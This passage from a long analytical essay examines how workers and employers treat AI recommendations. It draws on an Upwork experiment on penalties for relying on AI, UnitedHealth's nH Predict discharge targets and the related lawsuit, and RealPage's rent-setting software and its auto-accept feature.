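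The firm promised to invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI system's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see.

Almog gave workers little reason to avoid the AI system. The instructions said that it was right 85% of the time, and that the specialist would score workers on how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same task with the same AI help. Even so, workers switched less often when their switching was visible, on 26.2% of images compared with 30.5% when it was private. Counting only the images on which the worker and the AI system initially disagreed, a little under half of the total, the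 rate fell from 64% to 56%.

Final accuracy fell as well, from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI system's mistakes. In the private group, switching raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. When Almog cancelled 14% of that group's switches at random in the data, the gain dropped to 20.4 points, almost the same as the actual gain of 20.3 points among workers who knew they were visible. The extra recommendations these workers refused were therefore no better chosen than a random selection.

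Differences in trust probably don't explain the result. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups saw the same kind of recommendations and read the same description of the AI system, so their beliefs about the system should have been about equal on average. The experiment therefore comes close to the ideal test of incentives, in which only the consequences of a choice change.

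Workers may have inferred that switching was bad because the firm chose to show an evaluator how often they did it, whatever its instructions said about accuracy. Almog dealt more thoroughly with the fear of being replaced by AI. The firm had fixed the number of second jobs at 30% of participants, so workers couldn't reduce that number by showing how useful the AI system was. They could still have worried about their longer-term prospects.

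The money at stake was small. The chance of an invitation was 22% for workers in the lowest tenth of scores and 40% for those in the highest, a difference worth $3.60 on average for a $20 job. Workers didn't know the formula and may have imagined a bigger difference.

In Almog's online experiment for *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, concern about image also reduced reliance on AI, even though participants' image had no bearing on their pay. The task was the same, but the participants came from Prolific, a website for research volunteers. The 2025 version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes their concern as something like embarrassment or stress.

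### What workers thought AI use would reveal

Asking workers why they avoided the AI system might have produced polite answers, so Almog gave them a choice that seemed to have real consequences. Firms on Upwork leave public feedback that later employers can read. After the task, each worker chose whether the last sentence of their feedback would describe them as hard-working, skilled at such tasks, or confident in their own judgement.

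Workers in the private group chose a sentence for feedback that did not reveal their AI use. Those in the visible groups learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average, and that their chosen sentence could help if heavy use worried an employer. A worker who feared seeming lazy would have an obvious reason to choose the sentence about hard work.

| Sentence chosen | AI use stays private | Feedback would disclose AI use |
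|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skilled | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confident in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share who wanted to appear confident more than doubled. Almog concludes that workers feared heavy AI use would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important in work involving AI.

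One weakness of the method is that the instructions raised the possibility that heavy AI use would worry employers. A worker who had never thought about this might then have picked the sentence that most directly contradicts "relies on AI". Hard work also remained the most popular choice in both groups, so confidence was a growing concern but not the main one. Still, some workers do seem to have feared disclosure. When Almog asked the visible groups whether they objected to the feedback including their AI use, about 30% did, and the firm left it out for everyone.

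Almog also told half of the workers whose switching was visible that the HR specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork and had no need to worry about their quality. This reassurance made no detectable difference. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points with it and by 4.0 without it. The reassurance should have helped if workers avoided AI because a stranger might take them for incompetent.

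In the questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations and that they tried to meet them by using less AI. A colleague of ten years might still have less to prove, since one paragraph in the instructions for a half-hour job is a weak substitute for a long working relationship.

### Workers who penalised AI use themselves

Almog doesn't report whether the HR specialist actually gave lower scores for AI use, so the workers' fear may have been mistaken. But the workers themselves gave lower scores for AI use when they evaluated others. In the second job, 93 workers from the visible groups each scored 20 of the other returning workers, knowing only their accuracy and how often they had switched. They had a financial reason to judge carefully. Each would be paired with someone they had scored, with better odds of getting someone they had scored highly,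 and would earn 25 cents for every correct answer that partner gave.

An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one more wrong answer. By these weights, someone with 70% accuracy who switched on 10% of images would score about four points higher than someone with 80% accuracy who switched on 50%. Switching had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of those 70.

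This isn't necessarily prejudice. Suppose two workers both finished with 80% accuracy, one after switching on 10% of images and the other after switching on 60%. The worker who switched on 10% must have got at least 70% right unaided, while the other may have got only 20%, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer the stronger worker. But workers would still have the AI system in the second job, so a willingness to take good advice could matter as much as unaided skill. Almog doesn't report whether workers who switched less were more accurate the second time, which would help to show whether the evaluators were making a mistake.

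Other studies find similar penalties. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. They did so with real payments to gig workers as well as in imagined cases, and the effect seemed to be linked to how much effort and agency people saw in the worker. Almog also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

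### Why the penalties go in opposite directions

Almog's model of the Upwork task can represent both penalties. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the probability that the AI system is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is at or below κ. If the evaluator also reacts to switching, the worker switches when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, the weight that workers applied to each other, the threshold is 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer would then keep it, despite believing that the AI system is more likely to be right.

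If the evaluator penalises overrides instead, λ is negative. At −0.10 the threshold rises to 0.95, and a worker who is 90% sure would give up an answer they think is better than the AI system's. Kremer's managers and Almog's evaluators would change people's actions in opposite directions without changing their beliefs. The model doesn't explain why λ should be positive in one workplace and negative in another.

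One possible explanation is that the two groups of evaluators saw different things. On Upwork, workers answered before they saw the recommendation, and evaluators could see how often they had abandoned their own answer. A worker whose first answer matched the recommendation looked independent. In many jobs the recommendation comes first, so evaluators cannot tell what a worker who agrees with it would have done alone, and overrides stand out. How a firm records decisions could therefore determine which behaviour looks suspicious.

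Almog found that visibility matters, but every worker did the steps in the same order. Kremer and colleagues varied how many recommendations managers could see. Their experiment can't yet answer the question without results for each group.

An override can also look like skill or insubordination, depending on whose decision the evaluator thinks it is. On Upwork, the answer was the worker's to give and the AI system offered a second opinion, so deferring to it too often could look weak. The workers' feedback choices are evidence that they worried about this. A manager who sees the recommendation as standard procedure may instead view an override as a refusal to follow it, but the summaries of the bonus experiment give no evidence on whether managers felt disobeyed.

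Who chose the system may also matter. A regional director who bought the scheduling software has a reason to resent the hotel manager who keeps correcting it. The Upwork evaluators had no such reason, because the firm supplied the AI system and they only used it or scored people who did. Neither experiment appears to have tested this explanation by varying who chose the system.

The purpose of the evaluation isn't enough to explain the difference either. Almog's evaluators were choosing people for future work and might have looked for talent, while Kremer's managers were paying for a decision already made. But the participants in Kim and colleagues' studies were also setting pay, and they penalised AI use. However, they were comparing people who used AI with people who didn't, while everyone in Kremer's bonus experiment received recommendations. The findings are therefore compatible, because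 evaluators could pay a worker less for having AI help and even less for ignoring it.

The same person might face both penalties. A hotel manager may seem unnecessary to the owner after accepting every roster the AI recommends, or expensive after rejecting too many. Some staff may pretend to use AI if their employer rewards visible use.

### When an employer has reason to penalise overrides

One successful override is weak evidence of good judgement, so cutting a bonus after one is less perverse than it looks. Suppose staff choose between two options, so that an override is right whenever the recommendation is wrong. Of 100 people who override once, 10 are skilled and right 90% of the time, while the other 90 are right 20% of the time. These success rates are invented, but the one-in-ten split is similar to what Angelova and colleagues found among bail judges.

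The skilled group would produce 9 successful overrides and the rest would produce 18. Only a third of the 27 people whose override worked would be skilled, and the chance that the next override by someone in this group was right would be about 43%. A manager who knew nothing else about them would still prefer them to follow the recommendation. After two successes in a row, that chance would rise to about 68%, and the manager should want them to keep overriding.

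An employer also has more reason to discourage overrides when staff have no information that the system lacks. The Upwork task was close to this. No worker alone was as accurate as the AI system, and accepting every recommendation would have produced 85% accuracy, compared with the 79.1% that workers achieved in private. In Almog's model, any reward or penalty for using AI makes workers less accurate, but the model assumes that they know when their own answer is better. These workers apparently overestimated their own answers, so a mild penalty for overriding would probably have helped most of them, but their evaluators penalised them for accepting recommendations instead.

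Even there, a quarter of the workers in the private group beat the AI system's 85% by combining its recommendations with their own judgement. A penalty on every override would discourage these workers too. It would be even harder to defend where the employer keeps a person in the process specifically to catch the system's errors, because it would punish that person for doing their job.

An employer could instead judge people on their record over many overrides, and ask for their reason each time they override so that it is easier to tell knowledge from luck. But staff would have to keep overriding long enough to build up a record. If the first few overrides cost them part of their bonus, skilled staff may stop before their record shows their skill.

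## UnitedHealth reviewers held to an algorithm's discharge dates

An employer can indirectly discourage overrides by setting staff a target for how closely their results match the software's predictions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group, set such a target for staff who oversaw older patients' stays in nursing homes. The patients were recovering from strokes, falls and operations, and a program called nH Predict estimated how long each would need to stay.

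These patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it doesn't cover. It must still cover whatever traditional Medicare would, including up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

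Much of what is known about the target comes from four articles by Ross and Herman (2023) for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prize page *Finalist*. UnitedHealth Group has since described its procedures in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn declarations from its managers.

### From a prediction to the end of payment

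nH Predict compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnosis and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program then estimates the length of stay, the amount of therapy needed, the likely recovery and the help the patient will need afterwards. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted a stay of 16.6 days.

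According to UnitedHealth Group, this information goes to nursing homes, coordinators, patients and families. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that her clients never received the report and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself.

The company describes the steps that follow roughly like this:

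1. The prediction helps the coordinator choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for care.
2. The coordinator collects the nursing home's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who works for naviHealth. Coordinators cannot refuse care themselves.
3. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. If not, the patient receives a notice that payment will end.
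4. The patient can appeal, first to an outside contractor and eventually to a judge.

Former coordinators described the second step differently. They told Ross and Herman that they had to ask a medical director for an extension, and that most of their requests failed. In either version, a coordinator who doesn't press for more days leaves the patient's case with a doctor who may end payment.

### How the target worked

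Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that coordinators' target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. The target applied to the combined days of all of a coordinator's patients, so one patient could stay longer if others left early.

Suppose a coordinator has ten patients and the program predicts 17 days for each, or 170 days in all. Nine leave on the predicted date. The tenth is still on an antibiotic drip, and the coordinator is sure this patient needs five more days.

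| Extra days for the tenth patient | Total days | Over the prediction | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 0% | Met | Met |
| 1 | 171 | 0.6% | Met | Met |
| 2 | 172 | 1.2% | Met | Missed |
| 5 | 175 | 2.9% | Met | Missed |
| 6 | 176 | 3.5% | Missed | Missed |

The coordinator could support the five days under the 2022 target, but under the 2023 target could do so only if other patients left a total of four days early. The prediction is still officially advice, but the coordinator must account for going over a budget of days. Being right about the antibiotics doesn't change the total, so in the bail model's terms this is a flat cost of disagreement.

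A small caseload makes the target harder to meet. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the number of days each patient needs varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of six days. For a coordinator with 27 patients, the average deviation would have a standard deviation of 6 / √27, or about 1.15 days. A 1% target on a 17-day prediction allows only 0.17 days, or about four hours. Even if every patient left exactly when ready, chance alone would put the coordinator over the limit about 44% of the time. Across 10,000 patients, the average would exceed the limit less than 1% of the time.

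It therefore matters whether naviHealth applied the target to the company or to individuals. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look into the reasons. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual coordinator's goals for 2023.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient who returned to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 would give the coordinator 14 spare days, even though the return was a poor outcome for the patient. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays, so the change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks. One internal presentation showed that coordinators met the 1% target early in 2023 but went over it by the summer.

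Former coordinators said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal isn't clear evidence that coordinators were fired for missing that target alone.

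Following the predicted date could also cause trouble, because patients could appeal. Appeals usually added several days to a stay, and Lynch said her supervisor complained that too many of her patients were appealing.

### What the coordinators believed

Several former staff told Ross and Herman that nH Predict helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported using it because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to pick up an infection there. The former staff objected to how naviHealth used the predictions after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought the company in 2020. They said the estimates had previously helped them plan, but after the purchase they had to meet the predicted dates.

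The reviewers distrusted particular predictions. One coordinator was immediately sceptical when the program predicted discharge after 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. Lynch called the 1% target "insane" because it made no allowance for complications such as pneumonia.

The strongest evidence of their doubts comes from internal messages written in 2021, before any reporter or lawyer had asked about their disagreement. Staff in at least two states complained about decisions to end payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, and one employee wrote that Medicare's rules on such treatment were "pretty clear cut-and-dried".

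In those cases, though, the coordinators had recommended more care and the doctors had overruled them. The evidence that coordinators themselves followed dates they distrusted comes from interviews, in which former coordinators said they often had to choose between their job performance and their conscience, and that some didn't dare ask for extensions.

Ross and Herman interviewed five former employees for one article and three for another, most of them anonymously. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters, and naviHealth now has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continued stays, so the interviews can't show how common the conflict was. The target itself appears in the company's documents, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

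### Does the tool decide coverage?

UnitedHealth has consistently said since 2023 that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria. Nothing made public shows the program ending a patient's payments by itself, but a doctor's approval doesn't rule out that the prediction influenced the decision.

The timing of a denial doesn't prove that the algorithm's prediction influenced it. In 2020 nH Predict estimated a discharge date of about 18 August for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. A couple of days after that date, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, told her that payment had ended, although she still couldn't put weight on the leg. The group acknowledges that the program helps to set review dates, so denials would cluster around the predicted date even if the doctors never looked at the prediction.

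Frances Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's answer. According to Ross and Herman, a medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a judge later called its decision "at best, speculative". But Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealthcare, and this was in 2019, when naviHealth had a different owner.

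A training document from after the takeover also instructed coordinators to cite nH Predict in arguments over coverage. If a nurse said it was unsafe for a patient to leave, coordinators were to reply that the program had compared the patient with similar people, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

The company's sworn evidence is narrower than its lawyers' argument. The lawyers say in their brief that medical directors "have never relied on" nH Predict to deny prior authorisation, which is approval before a patient enters a facility. They cite a declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, but she says only that naviHealth does not, in the present tense, use the program to deny care. She doesn't say that medical directors never relied on it. She also says that from 2019 until May 2023,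 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing home care to a medical director. So for about four years, the prediction was part of the process leading to some of these decisions, however much or little weight the doctors gave it.

### The Senate's figures on denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The company's denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed over the period, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

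These figures cover prior authorisation, not how often naviHealth ended stays that had already begun. The 1% target applied to those stays, since a patient denied admission had no stay to compare with a prediction.

It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year, which would make the rise in denials coincide with its arrival. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began providing "certain" services in July 2019. Both could be true if naviHealth started with part of the work, but if it was already doing most of the work in 2019, the link to the rise in denials is weaker.

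The rate at CVS, another of the three insurers, stayed fairly stable, so an industry-wide change probably doesn't explain the whole increase at UnitedHealthcare. But UnitedHealthcare was testing other automation too, and the subcommittee did not establish that nH Predict caused the rise. It said the data were troubling whether they reflected technology or human discretion.

The subcommittee found a January 2022 company presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that nH Predict made decisions about admission.

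### Who gained from shorter stays

UnitedHealth declined to tell Ross and Herman how much naviHealth saved it. In a 2022 paper, Patrick Conway, who ran the unit that included naviHealth, and colleagues at Optum put the average saving at more than 20% per episode of care. From this and other data, Ross and Herman estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year. naviHealth's earlier owners had already profited as its price rose from $410 million in 2015 to $2.5 billion in 2020.

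Moving patients home saves money. The Senate subcommittee calculated that in 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but the difference is probably still large.

Patients who were ready to leave also benefited, because they got home sooner. Millam's stay left a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later ruled should be paid in full. The coordinators who spoke to Ross and Herman talked about keeping their jobs and did not mention receiving a share of the savings.

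### Other reasons to follow the date

Workload could affect behaviour in much the same way as the target. One coordinator had 27 patients, rising to 40 in one busy week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Someone that busy might accept the predicted date because arguing for another one takes time. The doctors may have been rushed as well. A supervisor told staff that one medical director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", although naviHealth said that it was unaware of such complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents.

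But managers pushed back when coordinators did find time to ask for an extension, and workload doesn't explain that. Former staff said coordinators who asked repeatedly could face questions about whether they needed retraining.

Some of the people involved may have agreed with the date. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, so a doctor could sincerely think a patient was ready to leave. Even Lynch thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for one man who couldn't yet manage his stairs after knee surgery. In Millam's case, an outside contractor sided with the insurer before the judge ruled in her favor. Most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned, according to federal records cited by Ross and Herman, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

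The doctors' own beliefs are largely unknown. UnitedHealth Group has agreed to produce documents showing that the doctors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied. The evidence of pressure is therefore much stronger for coordinators than for the doctors who made the final decisions.

Former staff said they used the same program before and after naviHealth changed owners in 2020, but that the consequences of departing from it became worse. If they are right, and staff did follow the program more closely after the takeover, greater trust in it is unlikely to be the reason. However, naviHealth also hired many more clinical staff and standardised their training after the takeover, and the pandemic was disrupting care at the same time. Nobody has published figures on how closely stays matched the program's predictions before and after the takeover.

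### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the complaint also accuses the companies of disciplining employees who didn't strictly follow the program. The court has not ruled on whether these allegations are true.

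In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, since UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs' cases, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

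UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March. The company must hand over records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators, and of medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It must also hand over any projections of savings from buying naviHealth, but not the source code for nH Predict. The court left open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage.

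The case was still at a preliminary stage in August 2026, when the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). By then, five of the eight plaintiffs were patients' estates, according to the caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026).

The personnel records and data on individual stays could together help show whether coordinators followed the predictions under pressure or because they agreed with them. If coordinators supported fewer extra days for similar patients when they were close to their limit than when they had days to spare, their beliefs about the patients would not explain the difference. Records from before 2020 could also show whether stays moved closer to the predictions after UnitedHealth took over.

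## Property managers between owners and rent-setting software

naviHealth's coordinators answered to the company that set their target. The person who sets an apartment's rent may have to satisfy both an employer and the employer's client, the investor who owns the building. Many American landlords also deal with RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents every day and whose staff advise landlords on how to use it.

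The U.S. Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it helped competing landlords pool confidential data and align their rents. In January 2025 they added six property management companies as defendants. RealPage has since settled with the department without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the department's claims remain allegations.

### From the software to the leasing office

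Some landlords manage their own buildings, and others hire a management company. One of the six defendants, Willow Bridge of Dallas, manages over 240,000 apartments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, the company decides rents and renewal terms for the buildings it manages, and it has a revenue management group as well as employees who run the properties. A site usually has a manager and leasing agents, who show apartments and sign up renters. A regional manager typically supervises several sites.

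The rent recommendation passes through these people roughly as follows:

1. The software predicts how likely new renters are to apply and how likely current tenants are to renew. It does this for each floor plan, which is a group of similar apartments in one building.
2. It weighs expected supply and demand against the number of leases the building is aiming for, and recommends a rent. Extra rules, called guardrails, can raise or limit the figure.
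3. Each morning a property manager accepts the recommendation, keeps the previous day's rent or overrides it.
4. The software also works out rents for individual apartments, which a leasing agent can then quote to renters.

The regional manager and the owner can influence the morning decision without taking part in it. They may help decide how full the building should be or how the software is set up, and they can ask why a site's staff keep departing from the software's recommendations.

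### Why designers wanted less bargaining

In 2022 ProPublica reported that RealPage discouraged landlords from bargaining with renters. One of the developers of its rent-setting algorithm said that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated pricing. In a broadcast interview carried by WKAR (2022), ProPublica's reporter Heather Vogell said that, according to the developer, property managers shared this worry. RealPage's customers, as well as its engineers, therefore seem to have wanted to limit the agents' discretion.

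RealPage had also recommended that some landlords accept lower occupancy so they could charge higher rents and earn more overall. Suppose a building has 100 identical apartments. At $1,500 a month, it fills 97 and collects $145,500. At $1,560, it fills 95 and collects $148,200. The owner receives an extra $2,700 a month, but the leasing agent sees two more empty apartments and several applicants who decided not to rent.

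In that building, the higher rent would drive people away, as the agent believes, but it would also bring in more money, as the software forecasts. So an agent who thinks the rent is too high doesn't necessarily distrust the recommendation. They may believe the forecast but object to what the owner wants to do with it.

Little of this evidence comes from leasing agents. A developer's opinion that they were too soft suggests that they would have charged less, but doesn't show whether they thought the software had misjudged the market. The Real Deal's *RealPage algorithm could be driving up rents* (2022), a trade report on ProPublica's findings, includes a more direct comment just below its headline, that the software "pushes you to go places that you wouldn't have gone". The speaker may have doubted the software's prices or been persuaded by them, and the comment doesn't show which.

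### What made accepting easier

The department alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations, mainly through an "auto accept" function and pricing advisers who monitored compliance.

Auto-accept puts a recommended rent into effect without review if it falls within certain limits. If the limit is a 3% change and the current rent is $2,000, a recommendation of $2,045 takes effect automatically, but one of $2,080 needs a person's review. If the limit applies to each day's change separately, five daily increases of 2% would raise the rent by more than 10%, to $2,208, without anyone having to approve it. On those days the site manager may have no opinion about the rent. The decision that matters is the earlier one to turn on auto-accept, which someone at head office may have made.

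Pricing advisers are RealPage employees who help landlords with the software's settings and may also advise on a building's rents or how full it should be. If an adviser follows up on overrides, the site manager has to discuss each one, even when the manager is right. In the bail model, this is a flat cost of disagreement. A landlord adds to that cost by making staff explain each override but not each acceptance.

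The software's alleged design also made overrides more necessary for charging low rents than high ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleges that the software would not recommend a rent below a "hard floor" based on competitors' properties, but could recommend one above the matching "soft ceiling".

Suppose the floor for a two-bedroom floor plan is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If the allegation is true, the software might eventually recommend $2,250 but would never recommend $1,750, so a manager who thought $1,750 was the right rent could charge it only by overriding the recommendation. Anything that discouraged overrides would therefore have affected managers who wanted to cut rents more than those who wanted to raise them.

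### RealPage's reply, and two figures for acceptance

RealPage's main defence is that its software only makes suggestions. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) argued that the US Justice Department's complaint supports this, because it uses "recommendations" or a variant more than 125 times in 87 pages and the department acknowledges in it that managers choose each morning whether to accept them. The firm read the complaint as alleging only agreements between RealPage and each subscriber, mainly to supply data.

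The right to refuse recommendations is a weaker defence if landlords rarely use it. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. After the department sued, RealPage said that customers accepted them less than half the time (Nylen and Willmer, 2024, *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*).

One side may be wrong. RealPage had a reason to prefer a low figure once it was a defendant, and the former employees may have been recalling the most compliant customers, since "as many as" describes a maximum. Customers may also have become more wary after ProPublica's articles. Or both figures could describe much the same behaviour, counted differently.

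In an invented example of 100 recommendations, landlords accept 45 unchanged, 30 of them through auto-accept. In another 45 cases, the manager keeps the previous day's rent or adjusts the recommended one, and the result is within 1% of the recommendation. In the last 10, the manager chooses a quite different rent.

| What counts as acceptance | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The final rent is within 1% of the recommendation | 90 of 100 | 90% |
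| The recommendation takes effect unchanged | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| A person reviews the recommendation and leaves it unchanged | 15 of 70 | 21% |

The first measure is probably the most relevant to renters, because paying $1,990 instead of the recommended $2,000 saves them little. The third better shows how managers use their discretion.

Daily recommendations can also make adherence rates misleading. If the software recommends a rent of $2,000 every day for a month and a manager wants to hold it at $1,950, the manager may record 30 rejections over a single disagreement. Another manager might accept every small daily change and override the software once, to make a large cut before a slow season. The second manager would have a far higher adherence rate, even though that one override might affect the building's income more than the first manager's 30 rejections.

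Even a low rate wouldn't prove that overriding was free of consequences, since staff may have overridden despite them.

### Reasons to accept a rent that looks too high

Even without pressure, a site manager had a good reason to defer to the software, because it used competitors' confidential data that the manager couldn't see, including the rents in signed leases. In one example the department cited, a RealPage executive told a landlord that such data could show when to raise a rent by $50 in a day instead of $10. A manager who would have chosen $10 might reasonably conclude that the software's recommendation reflected information about competitors.

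The recommendation could also become more accurate because other landlords followed theirs. ProPublica found one Seattle neighbourhood in which ten property managers oversaw 70% of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software. Suppose a manager there thinks $2,000 is too much because similar apartments nearby cost $1,900. If the managers of those apartments accept recommendations of about $2,000 too, renters lose the cheaper choice and the rent becomes achievable. The manager's distrust would have been justified at first and mistaken a month later, with no change to the software. (ProPublica's figures show who used the software in that neighbourhood, but not how often they accepted its rents.)

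Trust does not easily explain why managers in the rental market accept recommendations. A manager might trust a recommendation largely because they expect rivals to follow the same system. The department alleged that landlords understood this, and its complaint cites their use of a saying about a rising tide lifting all ships.

The settlement may help show why managers accepted the software's rents. RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data when the software generates a rent, with narrow exceptions, so managers have less reason to think it uses information they lack. If they accepted rents because of that data, they should now accept fewer. But RealPage must also stop rewarding acceptance, which could lower the acceptance rate too. The ban on rewards applied immediately, while RealPage had 180 days to change its use of data, so daily records from those months might help separate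 the effects of the two changes.

### How much pressure came from owners

The evidence of pressure is strongest for pressure from RealPage itself. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's advisers monitored compliance, and ProPublica separately reported that the company discouraged bargaining. The evidence of pressure from management companies is weaker and rests mainly on Vogell's account of what the developer said about the companies' doubts about leasing agents.

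The evidence that owners press managers to accept the software's rents is mostly inference. RealPage's marketing claimed that its software helped landlords beat the market by 3% to 7%, according to Vogell, and an owner who paid for it on that promise would probably be unhappy to learn that staff kept overriding it. The department's account of the case in its settlement papers deals with what RealPage and the landlords did as businesses. It doesn't describe an owner ordering a manager to accept a rent the manager distrusted, or what happened to site managers who refused. The papers contain nothing from an owner comparable to the naviHealth adherence target that STAT's reporters found in internal documents.

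Owners could have a strong influence without giving any such order. Management companies often charge a percentage of the rent they collect. At 3%, the company running the 100-apartment building above would earn $4,365 a month at the lower rent and $4,446 at the higher one. The extra $81 is hardly worth an argument with the site manager, but losing the contract would cost the company the whole fee. The company might therefore press its staff to follow the software because it expects the owner to ask about overrides, even if the owner never does. The site manager would feel this as pressure from an employer.

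When a landlord manages its own buildings, pressure from the owner is almost impossible to distinguish from pressure from the software and its advisers. Companies that manage buildings for many owners offer a better comparison. If one company, with the same software and RealPage adviser, overrode recommendations far less often for some owners than for others in similar buildings, the owners would be a likely cause. A building that changed owners but kept its manager would be even more informative. Contracts between owners and managers would also help, particularly any that require managers to accept a minimum share of recommendations.

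### What an owner may fairly ask

An owner can reply that none of this is improper, because the manager is the owner's agent and any discount comes out of the owner's money. If a leasing agent takes pity on an applicant and charges $1,900 for an apartment that would rent for $2,000, the owner loses $1,200 over a year's lease without having agreed to it. Limits on bargaining may also be fairer to renters, since agents with wide discretion might give the best deals to people they like. On this view, the developer's remark about empathy was a tactless description of the ordinary problem of employees being generous with other people's money.

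I find no fault with most of that reply as far as the agent's sympathy is concerned.

An owner's instruction to seek the market rent is a weaker reason to follow the software when the manager's objection concerns the apartment, because the instruction doesn't require the manager to accept the software's estimate of that rent. A site manager may know that the lift has been broken for a month or that a noisy building site has opened next door, and an override based on that knowledge serves the owner.

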